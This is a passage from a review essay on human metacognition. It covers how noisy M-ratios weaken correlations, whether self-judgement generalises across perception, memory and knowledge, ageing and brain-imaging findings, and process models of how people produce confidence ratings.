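A simple formula gives the amount by which unreliable M-ratios weaken a correlation. Suppose a person's measured score on each task is their true score plus a random error that is unrelated to anything else. On average, the errors don't change how much the two scores vary together, but they do increase the spread of each score. Reliability is the share of the spread (strictly, of the variance) that comes from true differences between people. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by both standard deviations, so

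observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Judging by Rahnev's assessment, a reliability of 0.4 is realistic for short tests.

The early studies that compared memory with perception had between 23 and 52 participants. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 52 people would detect it about three times in ten, and a study of 23 people about one time in seven. The null results from these studies are therefore weak evidence for separate faculties.

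Noise does not easily explain the whole contrast in the meta-analysis, though. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would be at most √(reliability₁ × reliability₂), so the average of 0.55 between sensory tasks implies that their scores have a reliability of at least about 0.55. If memory scores had a reliability of only 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between perception and memory would have appeared as about 0.23, just above the top of the meta-analysis's interval. Good self-judgement therefore probably carries over less between perception and memory than between two senses, unless the memory scores were even noisier or the mixed formats hid the connection.

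### Four tasks and a hierarchical model

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks in which each question had two possible answers. In the episodic memory task, participants studied 40 pairs of unrelated words, then saw one word of each pair and chose its partner. In the semantic memory task, they answered general-knowledge questions. In the visual task, they judged which of two circles held more dots. In the executive task, they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then picked the answer that combined the sum of the numbers with the letters, here 14AN. Each task had 40 trials, and after each answer participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

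When Mazancieux and colleagues calculated M-ratios separately for each person, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two of the six were significant after correction for multiple tests. They then used a hierarchical model, which estimates individuals and the population together. They assumed that the logarithms of a person's four true M-ratios come from a joint bell-shaped distribution, with an average and a spread for each task and a correlation for each pair of tasks. They also assumed that each person's ratings follow from these true M-ratios, with the random variation expected from 40 trials.

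The model attributes part of the scatter in people's scores to this random variation. A person whose ratings are consistent with almost any M-ratio has little influence on the result. The model estimates the correlation between true M-ratios, so it corrects for unreliability much as the formula does.

In *Does age affect metacognition?*, Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues (2025) gave slightly altered versions of these tasks to 442 people aged 18 to 79 and fitted the same kind of model. The table compares the results. Its second column of numbers is the first divided by 0.4, which is what the formula gives if every score is assumed to have a reliability of 0.4.

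| Pair of tasks | Mazancieux and colleagues, one person at a time | The same, divided by 0.4 | Mazancieux and colleagues, hierarchical | Meunier-Duperray and colleagues, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory and vision | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Episodic and semantic memory | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Episodic memory and executive | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Vision and semantic memory | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
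| Vision and executive | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Semantic memory and executive | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The simple correction and the hierarchical model mostly agree, so the higher figures are not surprising. They differ on the pair of memory tasks, where the model gave 0.41 and the simple correction 0.13. Those two estimates are still compatible, because the confidence interval for the uncorrected value of 0.05 extends to 0.19, which the correction raises to 0.48.

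Adjusting the correlations upward is right in principle, because the claim about a single faculty concerns people's abilities and not their scores on 40 trials, but no adjustment can replace missing data. The hierarchical estimate of the correlation between vision and semantic memory was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.94. Mazancieux and colleagues defended the hierarchical method with simulations in which it recovered the true correlations better than single-person estimates did. However, they generated the simulated data from the model they had fitted, so the simulations show only that the method works if its assumptions hold.

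The hierarchical model assumes that random errors on different tasks are unrelated. But participants did all four tasks in one session, so a tired or distracted person may have given less informative ratings throughout. Rahnev found that M-ratios were much more consistent between odd and even trials of a test than between days, which suggests that they partly reflect a person's state on the day. The model can't separate such a state from a lasting ability, and its correction for noise enlarges the contribution of both to the correlation between tasks.

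The data also had weaknesses. The average d′ on the executive task was 2.58, or about 90% correct. That is about four errors per person, which is little evidence of how well someone's ratings single out errors. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a preprint about a pilot study, reports that a reanalysis of the same data found ceiling effects, inflated accuracy and missing confidence ratings. Mazancieux and colleagues had registered a plan to use the type 2 AUC but switched to the M-ratio after collecting the data. The switch was sensible because the AUC depends on task performance, but it makes the later study a more important test.

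Meunier-Duperray and colleagues preregistered their correlation analysis. They found positive correlations for the same five pairs, with intervals that excluded zero, and again no clear correlation between episodic memory and vision. But the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.29, so even after the correction for noise, a person's M-ratio on one task accounts on average for less than a tenth of the variance in their M-ratio on another, far less than we would expect from a single faculty.

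The correlations provide some evidence that metacognition is separable from task performance. In the first study, d′ on the visual task was unrelated to d′ on the semantic task (r = −0.08), but the M-ratios correlated at 0.69. In the second, the d′ values were again unrelated (r = 0.01) and the M-ratios correlated at 0.29. General skill at the tasks therefore does not explain why some people's ratings were more informative on both. Intelligence does not seem to explain it either, since M-ratios on a perceptual task were unrelated to fluid intelligence in a sample of about 1,000 people.

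### What people might carry between tasks

People's tendency to feel sure (metacognitive bias) carries over between tasks far more strongly than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* reports correlations between two tasks done by more than 450 people. The correlation was 0.52 for general level of confidence, 0.26 for d′, 0.16 for meta-d′ and 0.09 for the M-ratio. Noise may explain part of this difference, because a person's average confidence is easier to measure than their M-ratio. In Meunier-Duperray's data, the correlations for metacognitive bias were between 0.64 and 0.78.

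Meunier-Duperray and colleagues suggest that people have a habitual level of confidence and apply it to whatever they do. This habit could also create some of the correlation in M-ratios, because the M-ratio partly depends on a person's overall confidence.

Self-judgement may also carry over because people can sense how difficult a question is. Mazancieux and colleagues point out that the visual and semantic tasks both offer cues to difficulty. Two circles with nearly equal numbers of dots look hard to tell apart, and most people know that a question about an obscure actor is harder than one about a famous one. Word pairs just memorised offer fewer such cues, which could explain why self-judgement in episodic memory and in vision correlate least.

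If this explanation is right, the shared ability is partly an ability to judge how hard questions are. A person who knew which questions most people get wrong could give informative ratings without monitoring their own thinking. As with staircases, this strategy works better when easy and hard trials are mixed, so a correlation between tasks that each have a wide range of difficulty may exaggerate how much self-monitoring they share.

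Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, controlled performance more tightly. Their preregistered study used tasks that adapted to each person and covered vision, episodic memory and two areas of general knowledge, nutrition and global economics. M-ratios correlated across tasks even after adjustment for cognitive ability, with up to 15–20% of the variance shared, which corresponds to correlations of up to about 0.39 to 0.45. Lund and colleagues interpret this as support for a general factor of metacognition.

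The two knowledge tasks had the lowest correlation of all, although they had the same format and matched in difficulty. If self-judgement were divided by subject matter into perception, memory and knowledge, these two should have correlated most. Lund and colleagues suggest that people differ in their prior beliefs about what they know. Someone who thinks they are good at economics and hopeless at nutrition might base their ratings on these beliefs and pay less attention to how sure they feel about a particular answer. The beliefs could be accurate for one topic and wrong for the other.

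*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, a 2026 analysis in *Psychological Science*, covers more tasks than any of these studies. It combines ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well structures specified in advance reproduce the observed correlations. For example, a single factor might influence the scores on all tasks, or separate factors might influence separate groups of tasks.

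The researchers found weak generality, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. A module here is a group of tasks whose scores correlate more with each other than with scores on other tasks, and it need not correspond to a place in the brain. Like Mazancieux and colleagues, they got higher correlations from hierarchical estimates. Two weakly linked modules fit the meta-analysis well, in which sensory tasks correlated strongly with each other and perception barely correlated with memory. Lund's two knowledge tasks fit less well, because one would expect them to belong to the same module.

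Monkeys show a similar gap between performance and self-judgement. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports daily scores for four monkeys on a perceptual task and a memory task. Across days, accuracy on one task correlated with accuracy on the other (r = 0.27), but M-ratios on the two tasks did not correlate (r = 0.11). However, an M-ratio from one day's trials is so noisy that the study could easily have missed a moderate true correlation.

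### Ageing as a test of a single faculty

If self-judgement were a single faculty that declined with age, it should decline on every task. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues found that the M-ratio fell with age for episodic memory and rose for general knowledge, while the M-ratios for the other two tasks did not change. The changes were small, and the interval for the rise in general knowledge only just excluded zero (0.003 to 0.13).

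Performance on the two memory tasks changed in the same directions, so the M-ratio may not have fully removed the effect of performance. In the studies by Rahnev and Guggenmos, however, M-ratios fell slightly as performance improved, so a leftover effect of that kind would have weakened the pattern that Meunier-Duperray and colleagues found.

Older people did worse on the visual and executive tasks, but their M-ratios stayed about the same, which is close to the missing half of a double dissociation. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues offer another explanation for the visual task. Its difficulty varied from trial to trial, and older people may have been guessing on more of the trials. Such a mixture of trials inflates the M-ratio and could have hidden a decline.

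In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023) tested 304 people aged 18 to 83 on short-term memory and visual judgement. Participants did at least 100 two-choice trials of each task, and staircases adjusted the difficulty to keep performance at about 71% correct. M-ratios were stable across the age range and correlated between the two tasks. This is further evidence that self-judgement in memory and perception is related when the task formats match and there are more trials.

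McWilliams and colleagues also asked people to predict how well they would do on the tasks compared with everyone else, and to rate themselves again afterwards. These overall ratings fell with age, but M-ratios did not. So a person can have a low opinion of their abilities and still judge individual answers well, which is another reason to doubt that self-judgement is a single ability.

Meunier-Duperray and colleagues conclude prematurely that self-judgement becomes more general in old age. They found correlations between tasks of 0.30 to 0.60 in people over 60 and 0.07 to 0.40 in younger people, but did not test this difference. The older group had at most 127 people, and some of the intervals were very wide (0.15 to 0.87 for vision and semantic memory).

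### Different brain regions for perception and memory

Behaviour alone can't show why M-ratios correlate across tasks. Fleming and colleagues (2010) linked perceptual self-judgement to grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex. McCurdy and colleagues (2013) scanned people who did both a perceptual task and a memory task. The perceptual M-ratio correlated with grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, and the memory M-ratio with grey matter in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

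The M-ratios for the two tasks also correlated with each other, at 0.47. In the statistical model that McCurdy's group found to fit the data best, each region supported self-judgement for one task, and the volumes of the two regions correlated across people. Someone with a large anterior prefrontal cortex also tended to have a large precuneus, and so tended to judge both kinds of answer well. Two separate abilities can therefore correlate, without a single faculty behind them, if the brain regions that support them develop together.

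Baird and colleagues measured resting-state connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task. In *Medial and lateral networks in anterior prefrontal cortex support metacognitive ability* (2013), they report that people who judged their perception well had stronger connectivity between the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies further back on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. People who judged their memory well had stronger connectivity between the inner part of the anterior prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. The same group (2015) also linked the two abilities to different stretches of white matter.

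Ye and colleagues (2018) tested the precuneus more directly with magnetic stimulation. Pulses over it made people's ratings of their memory less informative and left their ratings of perception unchanged. The New York patients showed the opposite pattern after anterior prefrontal damage, so together the two results would be a double dissociation between judging one's memory and judging one's perception. But the two results come from different people, tasks and kinds of disturbance, and results from magnetic stimulation have been hard to repeat.

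Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) looked for a confidence signal shared by perception and memory. They scanned people during a perceptual task and a memory task with matching formats, and trained a computer program to recognise from the pattern of brain activity whether a person felt sure or unsure. If a program trained on one task also works on the other, the brain region probably represents confidence in a similar way in both. The program worked across tasks in the back part of the medial frontal cortex and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is lower down on the inner surface. In the outer part of the right anterior prefrontal cortex, it worked only on the task it was trained on.

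So the brain may have a general signal of confidence alongside signals for particular tasks. But people who are sure answer faster and probably expect a reward, so a program that seems to recognise confidence may be detecting speed or expected reward instead. Morales and colleagues did not include reaction times in their analysis. Even if the brain does have a general signal, how well people judge themselves on one task could be unrelated to how well they do so on another. In the same experiment, people's M-ratios on the two tasks did not correlate, perhaps because a general signal can be accurate for one task and inaccurate for the other.

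### Whether the brain findings hold up

Several anatomical studies have linked the anterior prefrontal cortex to perceptual self-judgement, including those by Fleming's and McCurdy's groups and a later one by Allen and colleagues (2017). The special role of the precuneus in judging memory is less well established. Fleming's group also found a link between its grey matter and perceptual self-judgement, though only before correcting for a search of the whole brain. Heereman and colleagues (2015) found that its activity varied with confidence in a task about moving dots. In Morales's experiment, patterns of activity in the precuneus carried over between memory and perception.

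Small studies can agree for the wrong reasons. In a sample of 30 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.36 to be significant even in a single planned test, and a search of the whole brain requires a stricter threshold. Only large correlations reach significance, so published correlations are probably too high. Researchers can also find a brain region more easily when they are looking for one that earlier work named.

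Unreliable M-ratios make the problem worse. If the true correlation between grey matter in a region and perceptual self-judgement is 0.3, the scan measures grey matter perfectly and the M-ratio has a reliability of 0.4, the formula gives an observed correlation of 0.19. A study would need about 215 people for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. The studies by McCurdy, Baird and Morales had at most 52 people each. Mazancieux's study had 181 participants and Meunier-Duperray's had 442, but neither study included brain scans. A sample of that size, with scans and several hundred trials per task, could test both the anatomical findings and the correlations between tasks.

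## Whether a dissociation shows a separate system

When confidence becomes less informative but answers stay as accurate, researchers often infer that the brain has a separate system for judging its own answers. Whether this inference is valid depends on how the brain produces confidence. Psychologists have proposed more than a dozen process models, which specify each step from the stimulus to the answer and the rating. Three of them cover most of the disagreement about separate systems.

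### Three ways to produce confidence

In the one-signal model, people work like the ideal judge behind meta-d′. Each trial produces a number

x = ±d′/2 + noise,

with a plus for stimulus B, a minus for stimulus A, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of x decides the answer, and its distance from zero decides the rating. If both stimuli are equally common, the chance that the answer is right is

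1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|)).

For someone with a d′ of 1.35, who gets 75% right, an x of 0.5 means a 66% chance of being right and an x of 2 means 94%. The chance never falls below 50%, because x always favors the answer chosen from it. A person who worked like this could feel that they were guessing, but not that they had probably made a mistake.

The noisy read-out model adds one step. The person rates their confidence using an imperfect copy of the evidence,

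y = x + read-out noise,

where the read-out noise has nothing to do with the stimulus. Suppose again that d′ is 1.35 and the person is sure of half of their correct answers. If the read-out noise is half as large as the noise in x, the M-ratio is about 0.8. If it is equally large, the M-ratio is about 0.5, close to the average of the New York patients on the dot task.

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, prefer to put the noise in the thresholds for the ratings, an idea they first proposed in 2021. On each trial, one random factor multiplies every threshold's distance from zero. A factor of 1.5 moves one threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 2 to 3, so the thresholds for high ratings vary most. Shekhar and Rahnev call this the lognormal model because the logarithm of the factor is normally distributed. They find it more plausible than a noisy copy because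 people may fail to hold their thresholds steady over hundreds of trials.

The second-order model comes from Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*. Here x decides the answer, but the person can't consult x when rating their confidence. They have a second signal, y, which also tends to be higher for B than for A, and they know which answer they gave. The noise in the two signals is partly shared, and a correlation ρ expresses how much. After the answer "B", the person works out the chance of being right with Bayes' rule:

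P(right) = p(y | B) · P("B" | y, B) / [p(y | B) · P("B" | y, B) + p(y | A) · P("B" | y, A)].

The term p(y | B) is how well the second signal, y, fits stimulus B, and P("B" | y, B) is how likely the person was to answer "B" given that stimulus and signal.

Suppose ρ is zero and someone who is right 75% of the time answers "B", but y is −1.5, which points to A. The odds that their answer is right start at 3 to 1. If the second signal is as good as the first, a y of −1.5 is e^(1.35 × 1.5), or about 7.6, times as likely under A as under B. The odds therefore fall to 0.4 to 1, a 28% chance of being right. With ρ at 0.5 the chance is 29%, so in both cases the person knows they have probably made a mistake.

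If y contains no information about the stimulus that x lacks, y is just a noisy copy of x, as in the read-out model. So the two models differ in whether confidence draws on stimulus information that x lacks.

| | One signal | Noisy read-out | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gets less informative, answers stay as accurate | No | Yes | Yes |
| True M-ratio above 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Reliable awareness of one's own errors | No | No | Yes |

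In the second-order model, M-ratio exceeds 1 when the confidence signal y is informative and fairly independent of the decision signal x. If both signals have a d′ of 1.35 and ρ is zero, a person who is sure of half of their correct answers would be sure of 9% of their errors. An ideal judge in the one-signal model who is sure of the same share of correct answers would be sure of 19% of their errors. This gives an M-ratio of about 1.5 in the second-order model.

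The noisy read-out model can produce apparent awareness of errors, because noise sometimes pushes the copy across zero, toward the other answer. But the original answer is still right more often than not on these trials, so a person who changed it every time would lose accuracy. In the second-order model, by contrast, a person would gain accuracy by switching whenever their chance of being right fell below 50%.

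High M-ratios and awareness of errors don't prove that a second signal exists, because evidence from the same stimulus may keep arriving after the person has answered, especially if they answered in a hurry. People who press the wrong key under time pressure often know it at once, perhaps because they have now processed evidence they hadn't used when they answered.

### How the models fit people's ratings

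Shekhar and Rahnev fitted 14 models to three datasets. Participants said whether a grid held more X's or O's, which way a striped patch tilted, or which way a cloud of dots moved. Each person gave between 1,600 and 3,350 usable answers, far more than in most studies of self-judgement. The researchers scored the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each added parameter. The table ranks seven of the models, with 1 as the best.

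| Model | Letter grids (12 models, 59 people) | Striped patches (14 models, 20 people) | Moving dots (14 models, 45 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Noisy read-out, bell-curve noise | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Noisy read-out, lognormal thresholds | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Second-order | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Separate evidence for confidence, without Bayes' rule | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Evidence plus visibility | not tested | 4 | 2 |
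| Evidence for the chosen answer only | 11 | 12 | 1 |

The lognormal model fit best on the grids and the patches, and on the grids it beat the one-signal model by more than 1,000 points. Lognormal noise significantly improved the fit for only 67 of the 124 people, and the one-signal model described the others adequately. Many people may therefore lose little or no information between the decision and the rating on tasks like these.

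None of the models with separate signals for choice and confidence did well throughout, so Shekhar and Rahnev doubt that people use separate signals. Their results don't settle this, because the second-order model also assumes that people calculate their probability of being right and apply the same standards to it at every level of difficulty. A one-signal model with the same calculation came last on both tasks with several levels of difficulty, so the second-order model may have fallen short because of the calculation rather than the separate signals. A model with separate signals and no such calculation came second on the patches, although it ranked low in an analysis that allowed different people to follow different models.

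Shekhar and Rahnev also tested whether their fitting method could recover each model's parameters from simulated data. It could not reliably recover the second-order model's ρ in any of the three experiments. Since ρ represents how separate the evidence for confidence is from the evidence for the answer, it may be impossible to measure that separation from answers and ratings on simple tasks, however many trials a person does.

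With the moving dots, people were more confident in their errors when the motion was clear. The one-signal model predicts the opposite, which is the pattern experimenters look for in rats and monkeys. The evidence-plus-visibility model can explain the result because it treats confidence as a weighted sum of the evidence for the answer and the overall strength of the stimulus, so people feel surer of any answer when the dots move coherently. Shekhar and Rahnev combined this model with lognormal noise, and the combination fitted the moving dots best, 215 points ahead of the next model. On the patches it was 68 points behind the lognormal model, but the difference was not significant.

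*A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, a conference talk by Rausch, compares 11 models across 13 experiments, including the model that the M-ratio assumes. In every experiment, at least one other model fitted better than the M-ratio's model. Rausch concludes that the widespread reliance on the M-ratio is misplaced. This conclusion is too strong for comparisons in which groups match on d′ and general confidence, because a measure can be useful there even if its model is wrong in detail.

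The best model also varied with the task. The evidence-plus-visibility model or its lognormal version was best for masked patches, faint patches and moving dots. For judging which line was longer, the best model was one in which people collect evidence for confidence in parallel with evidence for the answer. For judging which display held more dots, the one-signal model was best. The New York patients showed their deficit on a dot-number task. If healthy people's confidence about dot numbers needs only the decision evidence, then damage that impairs only confidence must disturb a step that normally adds almost no noise, and the one-signal model has no such step.

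### Disturbing confidence in healthy people

Another way to test the models is to interfere with confidence without acting directly on the brain. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, had 53 students do a memory task alongside a visual one. Each trial started with one letter or four, which the student held in mind in alphabetical order. Then two noisy discs appeared for 33 milliseconds. The student said which contained a striped pattern and rated their confidence from one to four. Finally, the student saw a probe such as "T-3" and said whether T was the third letter in alphabetical order.

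Compared with one letter, four letters lowered both d′ and meta-d′ but did not significantly change the M-ratio. Maniscalco and Lau then divided the four-letter strings by how much sorting they needed. The table gives averages for the two experiments, excluding one outlier from each.

| Letters in memory | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.88 and 1.96 | 1.26 and 1.25 | 0.74 and 0.68 |
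| Four, mostly in order | 1.61 and 1.59 | 1.05 and 1.07 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Four, scrambled | 1.63 and 1.84 | 0.78 and 0.71 | 0.54 and 0.46 |

Scrambled strings lowered the M-ratio compared with mostly ordered strings (P = 0.006) and single letters (P = 0.003). Students were less confident in their correct answers and more confident in their errors, while their average confidence hardly changed, as one would expect if something had added noise to the ratings. They usually rated their confidence less than 400 milliseconds after answering, so they had little time to forget what they had seen.

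The result has some weak points. Each student did only about 100 trials with scrambled strings in the first experiment and 50 in the second, too few for a reliable individual M-ratio. Answers to the memory probe were no slower or less accurate with scrambled strings, so nothing else in the data confirms that these strings took more effort. In the second experiment d′ was higher with scrambled strings than with ordered ones, which on its own would lower the ratio. But meta-d′ was lower (P = 0.004), so the drop in the ratio does not come only from dividing by a larger d′.

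Maniscalco and Lau infer that perception and self-judgement depend on separate mechanisms. Their result counts against the one-signal model, in which nothing can affect the ratings without affecting the answers. But the noisy read-out model can explain it by assuming only that sorting letters makes the thresholds less stable. The second-order model could also explain it if sorting disturbed the second signal, but these data don't require a second signal. The average M-ratios were all well below 1.

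Cortese and colleagues (2016) used decoded neurofeedback to change people's confidence. They trained a computer program to recognise patterns of activity in frontal and parietal regions that went with high or low confidence on a visual task. Volunteers then lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc grow by changing their brain activity in any way they could. The disc grew when their activity resembled the target pattern. Volunteers rated themselves more confident on the visual task after training towards the high-confidence pattern, and less confident after training towards the low-confidence pattern. Neither kind of training changed their accuracy.

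The training changed metacognitive bias, which is weaker evidence against the one-signal model than a change in sensitivity, because a person with a single signal can become more confident just by lowering their thresholds. Cortese and colleagues argue that their data rule out a simple shift in how people used the rating scale. If they are right, the training changed how much confidence the same evidence produced, which the noisy read-out model can explain by rescaling the copy of x. The experiment counts most clearly against theories in which confidence directly expresses the true reliability of perception, because confidence moved in both directions while reliability stayed the same.

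### Why self-judgement can hardly exist alone

In all these experiments, self-judgement changed while performance stayed intact. The reverse, impaired performance with intact self-judgement, is hard to produce. In the one-signal model, if d′ is zero, correct answers and errors are equally likely to be called "sure". A noisy copy of the same evidence can't separate them any better.

The second-order model allows an exception, because y might carry information even if x does not. But on a question with two possible answers, a person who knows that their answer is wrong also knows the right one. Someone who scored 50% and had an independent second signal with a d′ of 1.35 could answer from that signal and score 75%. The insight would normally improve their performance, unless something prevented them from using it in time.

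Scott and colleagues (2014) reported something close to this exception, which they called blind insight. People learned to tell letter strings that followed hidden rules from strings that broke them. The researchers picked out people who performed at chance on one part of their answers, then examined the rest of those people's answers. Accuracy was still no better than chance, but people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This may be because they had learned some rules correctly and others the wrong way round, and were surer of the correct ones.

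The asymmetry is weaker when a question has many possible answers. A person who can't remember a name may reject several wrong ones without finding the right one, and amnesic patients can predict fairly well which answers they will recognise. But these predictions also depend on some surviving memory.

To look for the reverse case, impaired perception with intact metacognition, researchers compare efficiency instead of raw sensitivity, testing whether the M-ratio stays the same when d′ falls. This makes a double dissociation less informative than usual. In the one-signal model, poorer eyesight lowers d′ and leaves the M-ratio at 1, so a person could have impaired perception and normal efficiency without a separate system. In the noisy read-out model, the M-ratio can even rise. Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, points out that the ratio depends on performance once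 the read-out adds its own noise. Read-out noise of a fixed size degrades clean evidence more than poor evidence, so someone whose sight got worse could seem to judge their own accuracy better.

A double dissociation of this kind would therefore show only that there are two stages in sequence, which the parietal and microstimulation experiments in monkeys already suggest.

### From a fragile step to a faculty

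The process models give a reason why rating confidence might be more fragile than choosing. Choosing between two stimuli requires one threshold, and in most experiments its best position is obvious. Rating confidence from one to four requires three more thresholds on each side of that one, and a person has to work out where to put them and keep them there.

Maniscalco and Lau suggest that perception might suffer too if the perceptual task needed a more demanding threshold, for instance if people had to say whether a faint pattern was present. If perception did suffer, sorting letters would have impaired people's ability to hold a standard in mind, which they need for many judgements that aren't about themselves.

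Injections in two different brain regions impaired monkeys' judgements of different memories, which fragility does not easily explain. But this result is better evidence for several specialised read-outs than for a single faculty of metacognition.

Another objection is that a noisy step in judging one's own performance does not amount to a separate faculty. Shekhar and Rahnev expect that metacognitive noise reflects several ordinary influences, such as previous ratings, arousal and variation between stimuli. If researchers model these influences explicitly, they will need less unexplained noise. A treatment that seems to impair self-judgement might only make people more likely to repeat their last rating.

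Guggenmos distinguishes noise in reading out the evidence from noise in reporting the result. A person with noisy reports might know exactly how sure they are but use the rating scale erratically. Both kinds of noise make ratings less informative. His model estimates the amount of noise from the pattern of ratings, and in his simulations the estimates did not depend on performance, whereas the M-ratio did. But the model assumes that one kind of noise dominates.

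An M-ratio can be low without any noise. In the model that best fitted the moving-dots data, out of the original 14, people add up the evidence for each answer separately, choose the answer with the larger total, and rate their confidence from that total alone. Because they ignore the evidence against their answer, their M-ratio is always about 0.5. An ordinary habit of attention would therefore produce the same M-ratio as a serious deficit in self-judgement.

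Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. In the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Fleming describes confidence as an inference that draws on people's models of the world and of their own minds, which may be inaccurate. In the second-order model, for example, a person has to know how reliable both signals are. Someone who overestimated the second signal's reliability after an injury would misjudge their answers even if both signals and the calculation were intact. They would need to learn how their senses had changed, and practice with feedback might be enough.

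A genuine dissociation rules out the strict one-signal model and modestly supports separability, because it shows that at least one step affects confidence without affecting the answer. To show that a separate system evaluates the answer, we would also need evidence that confidence uses information the answer does not. The magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex are suggestive because they made confidence less accurate when they conflicted with the movement a person had made, and the second-order model treats the person's own response as evidence. But the movement could also influence how people use the confidence scale.

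Two additions to the usual experiment would help. The first is to let people change their answers, which would show whether the changes made them more accurate, as the second-order model predicts. For this test, the stimulus must disappear early and people must have plenty of time before they first answer. The second is to have people use the same scale to rate something other than their own accuracy, such as how different two groups of dots looked. This would show whether brain damage or a second task impairs graded judgements in general. If a patient's ratings of the dots became as erratic as their confidence ratings, the problem would not be specific to self-judgement.

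## Tasks in which performance depends on confidence

In most of the experiments that found a dissociation, participants chose between two answers and then rated their confidence. Researchers scored accuracy from the choices alone, so poor self-judgement could not lower it. Even the rats that had to wait for a reward had already made their choice, so misjudging it lost them only time or water. "Spared performance" in these experiments means that people and animals still make single, unrelated choices well.

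In ordinary work, people use their confidence to decide what to do next. They add up a column again, ask a colleague or write a note because they doubt themselves. If their confidence is inaccurate, the result can be wrong too.

### A task with ten steps

Suppose a solver must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the task correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose it can recheck any step it doubts, and that a recheck always corrects an error and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the solver flags half of its errors, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and the whole task right about 78% of the time. If it flags none, it still succeeds only 60% of the time. Both solvers would score 95% on a test of single steps without rechecks. The relative gap between them grows with the length of the task. Over 50 steps,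 the solver that flags half of its errors succeeds 28% of the time, and the other succeeds 8% of the time.

A solver that cannot tell which steps are wrong could also reach 78% by rechecking half of its steps at random, but that takes five rechecks per task. A solver that flags half of its errors and only 5% of its correct steps needs fewer than one on average. When rechecks are reliable and take little effort, the solver can recheck every step, so self-judgement only saves effort.

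Self-judgement matters more if a recheck is another attempt with the same 95% chance of success. Redoing steps at random then introduces as many errors as it fixes, on average, so the solver still finishes correctly 60% of the time. The solver that flags half of its errors and 5% of its correct steps does so about 75% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much a real deficit would lower performance. Suppose a healthy person and a New York patient each have their group's average M-ratio on the dot task, get 130 of 200 answers right, and are unsure about half of their correct answers. The healthy person would be unsure about 46 of their 70 errors and the patient about 41. If both could recheck every answer they doubted and always correct their errors, the healthy person would end up with about 176 right answers (88%) and the patient with about 171 (85.5%). A study with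 seven patients would almost certainly miss this difference. If ten such answers in a row had to be right, the healthy person would succeed about 28% of the time and the patient about 21%.

### Paying for a second look

These calculations assume that people act on their doubts. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) tested this with a task in which people judged whether the average colour of eight shapes was closer to red or to blue. The task can be hard because the average is close to the boundary, or because the eight colours vary a lot. The researchers matched the two versions for accuracy, but people were less confident and asked for more information when the colours varied more.

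In Desender, Murphy and colleagues' (2019) *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people earned 5 points for a correct final answer and lost 5 for an error. After a quick first answer, they could give up 1 point to see an easier version of the shapes before answering again. Turning an error into a correct answer is worth 10 points, so the second look improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who is already 95% sure should therefore never take it.

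On average, the 15 participants bought another look on 43% of the trials that offered one, but individuals ranged from 2% to 94%. People bought more looks in conditions where they were less confident, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty, accuracy and reaction time (P = 0.003). In the matched conditions, people again bought more looks when the colours varied, but this time their confidence did not differ between the two versions (P = 0.57). Something besides rated confidence, such as their slower responses to the varied colours, may have influenced them.

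The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a computer program to tell high from low confidence on trials without the offer of a second look, then applied it to trials with the offer. The program predicted better than chance when a person would buy a second look, using activity from about 350 to 700 milliseconds after the first answer. It used only trials with correct first answers, so it was not just detecting mistakes. The signal came too late to influence the first answer but early enough to influence the next action.

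### Speed and care on the next decision

People can also act on doubt by being more careful the next time. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (Desender, Boldt and colleagues, 2019) analysed three experiments in which 28, 16 and 23 participants judged moving dots, numbers of dots or average colours, with no feedback on the trials analysed. It used the drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. If the bounds are further apart, the person takes longer and is right more often.

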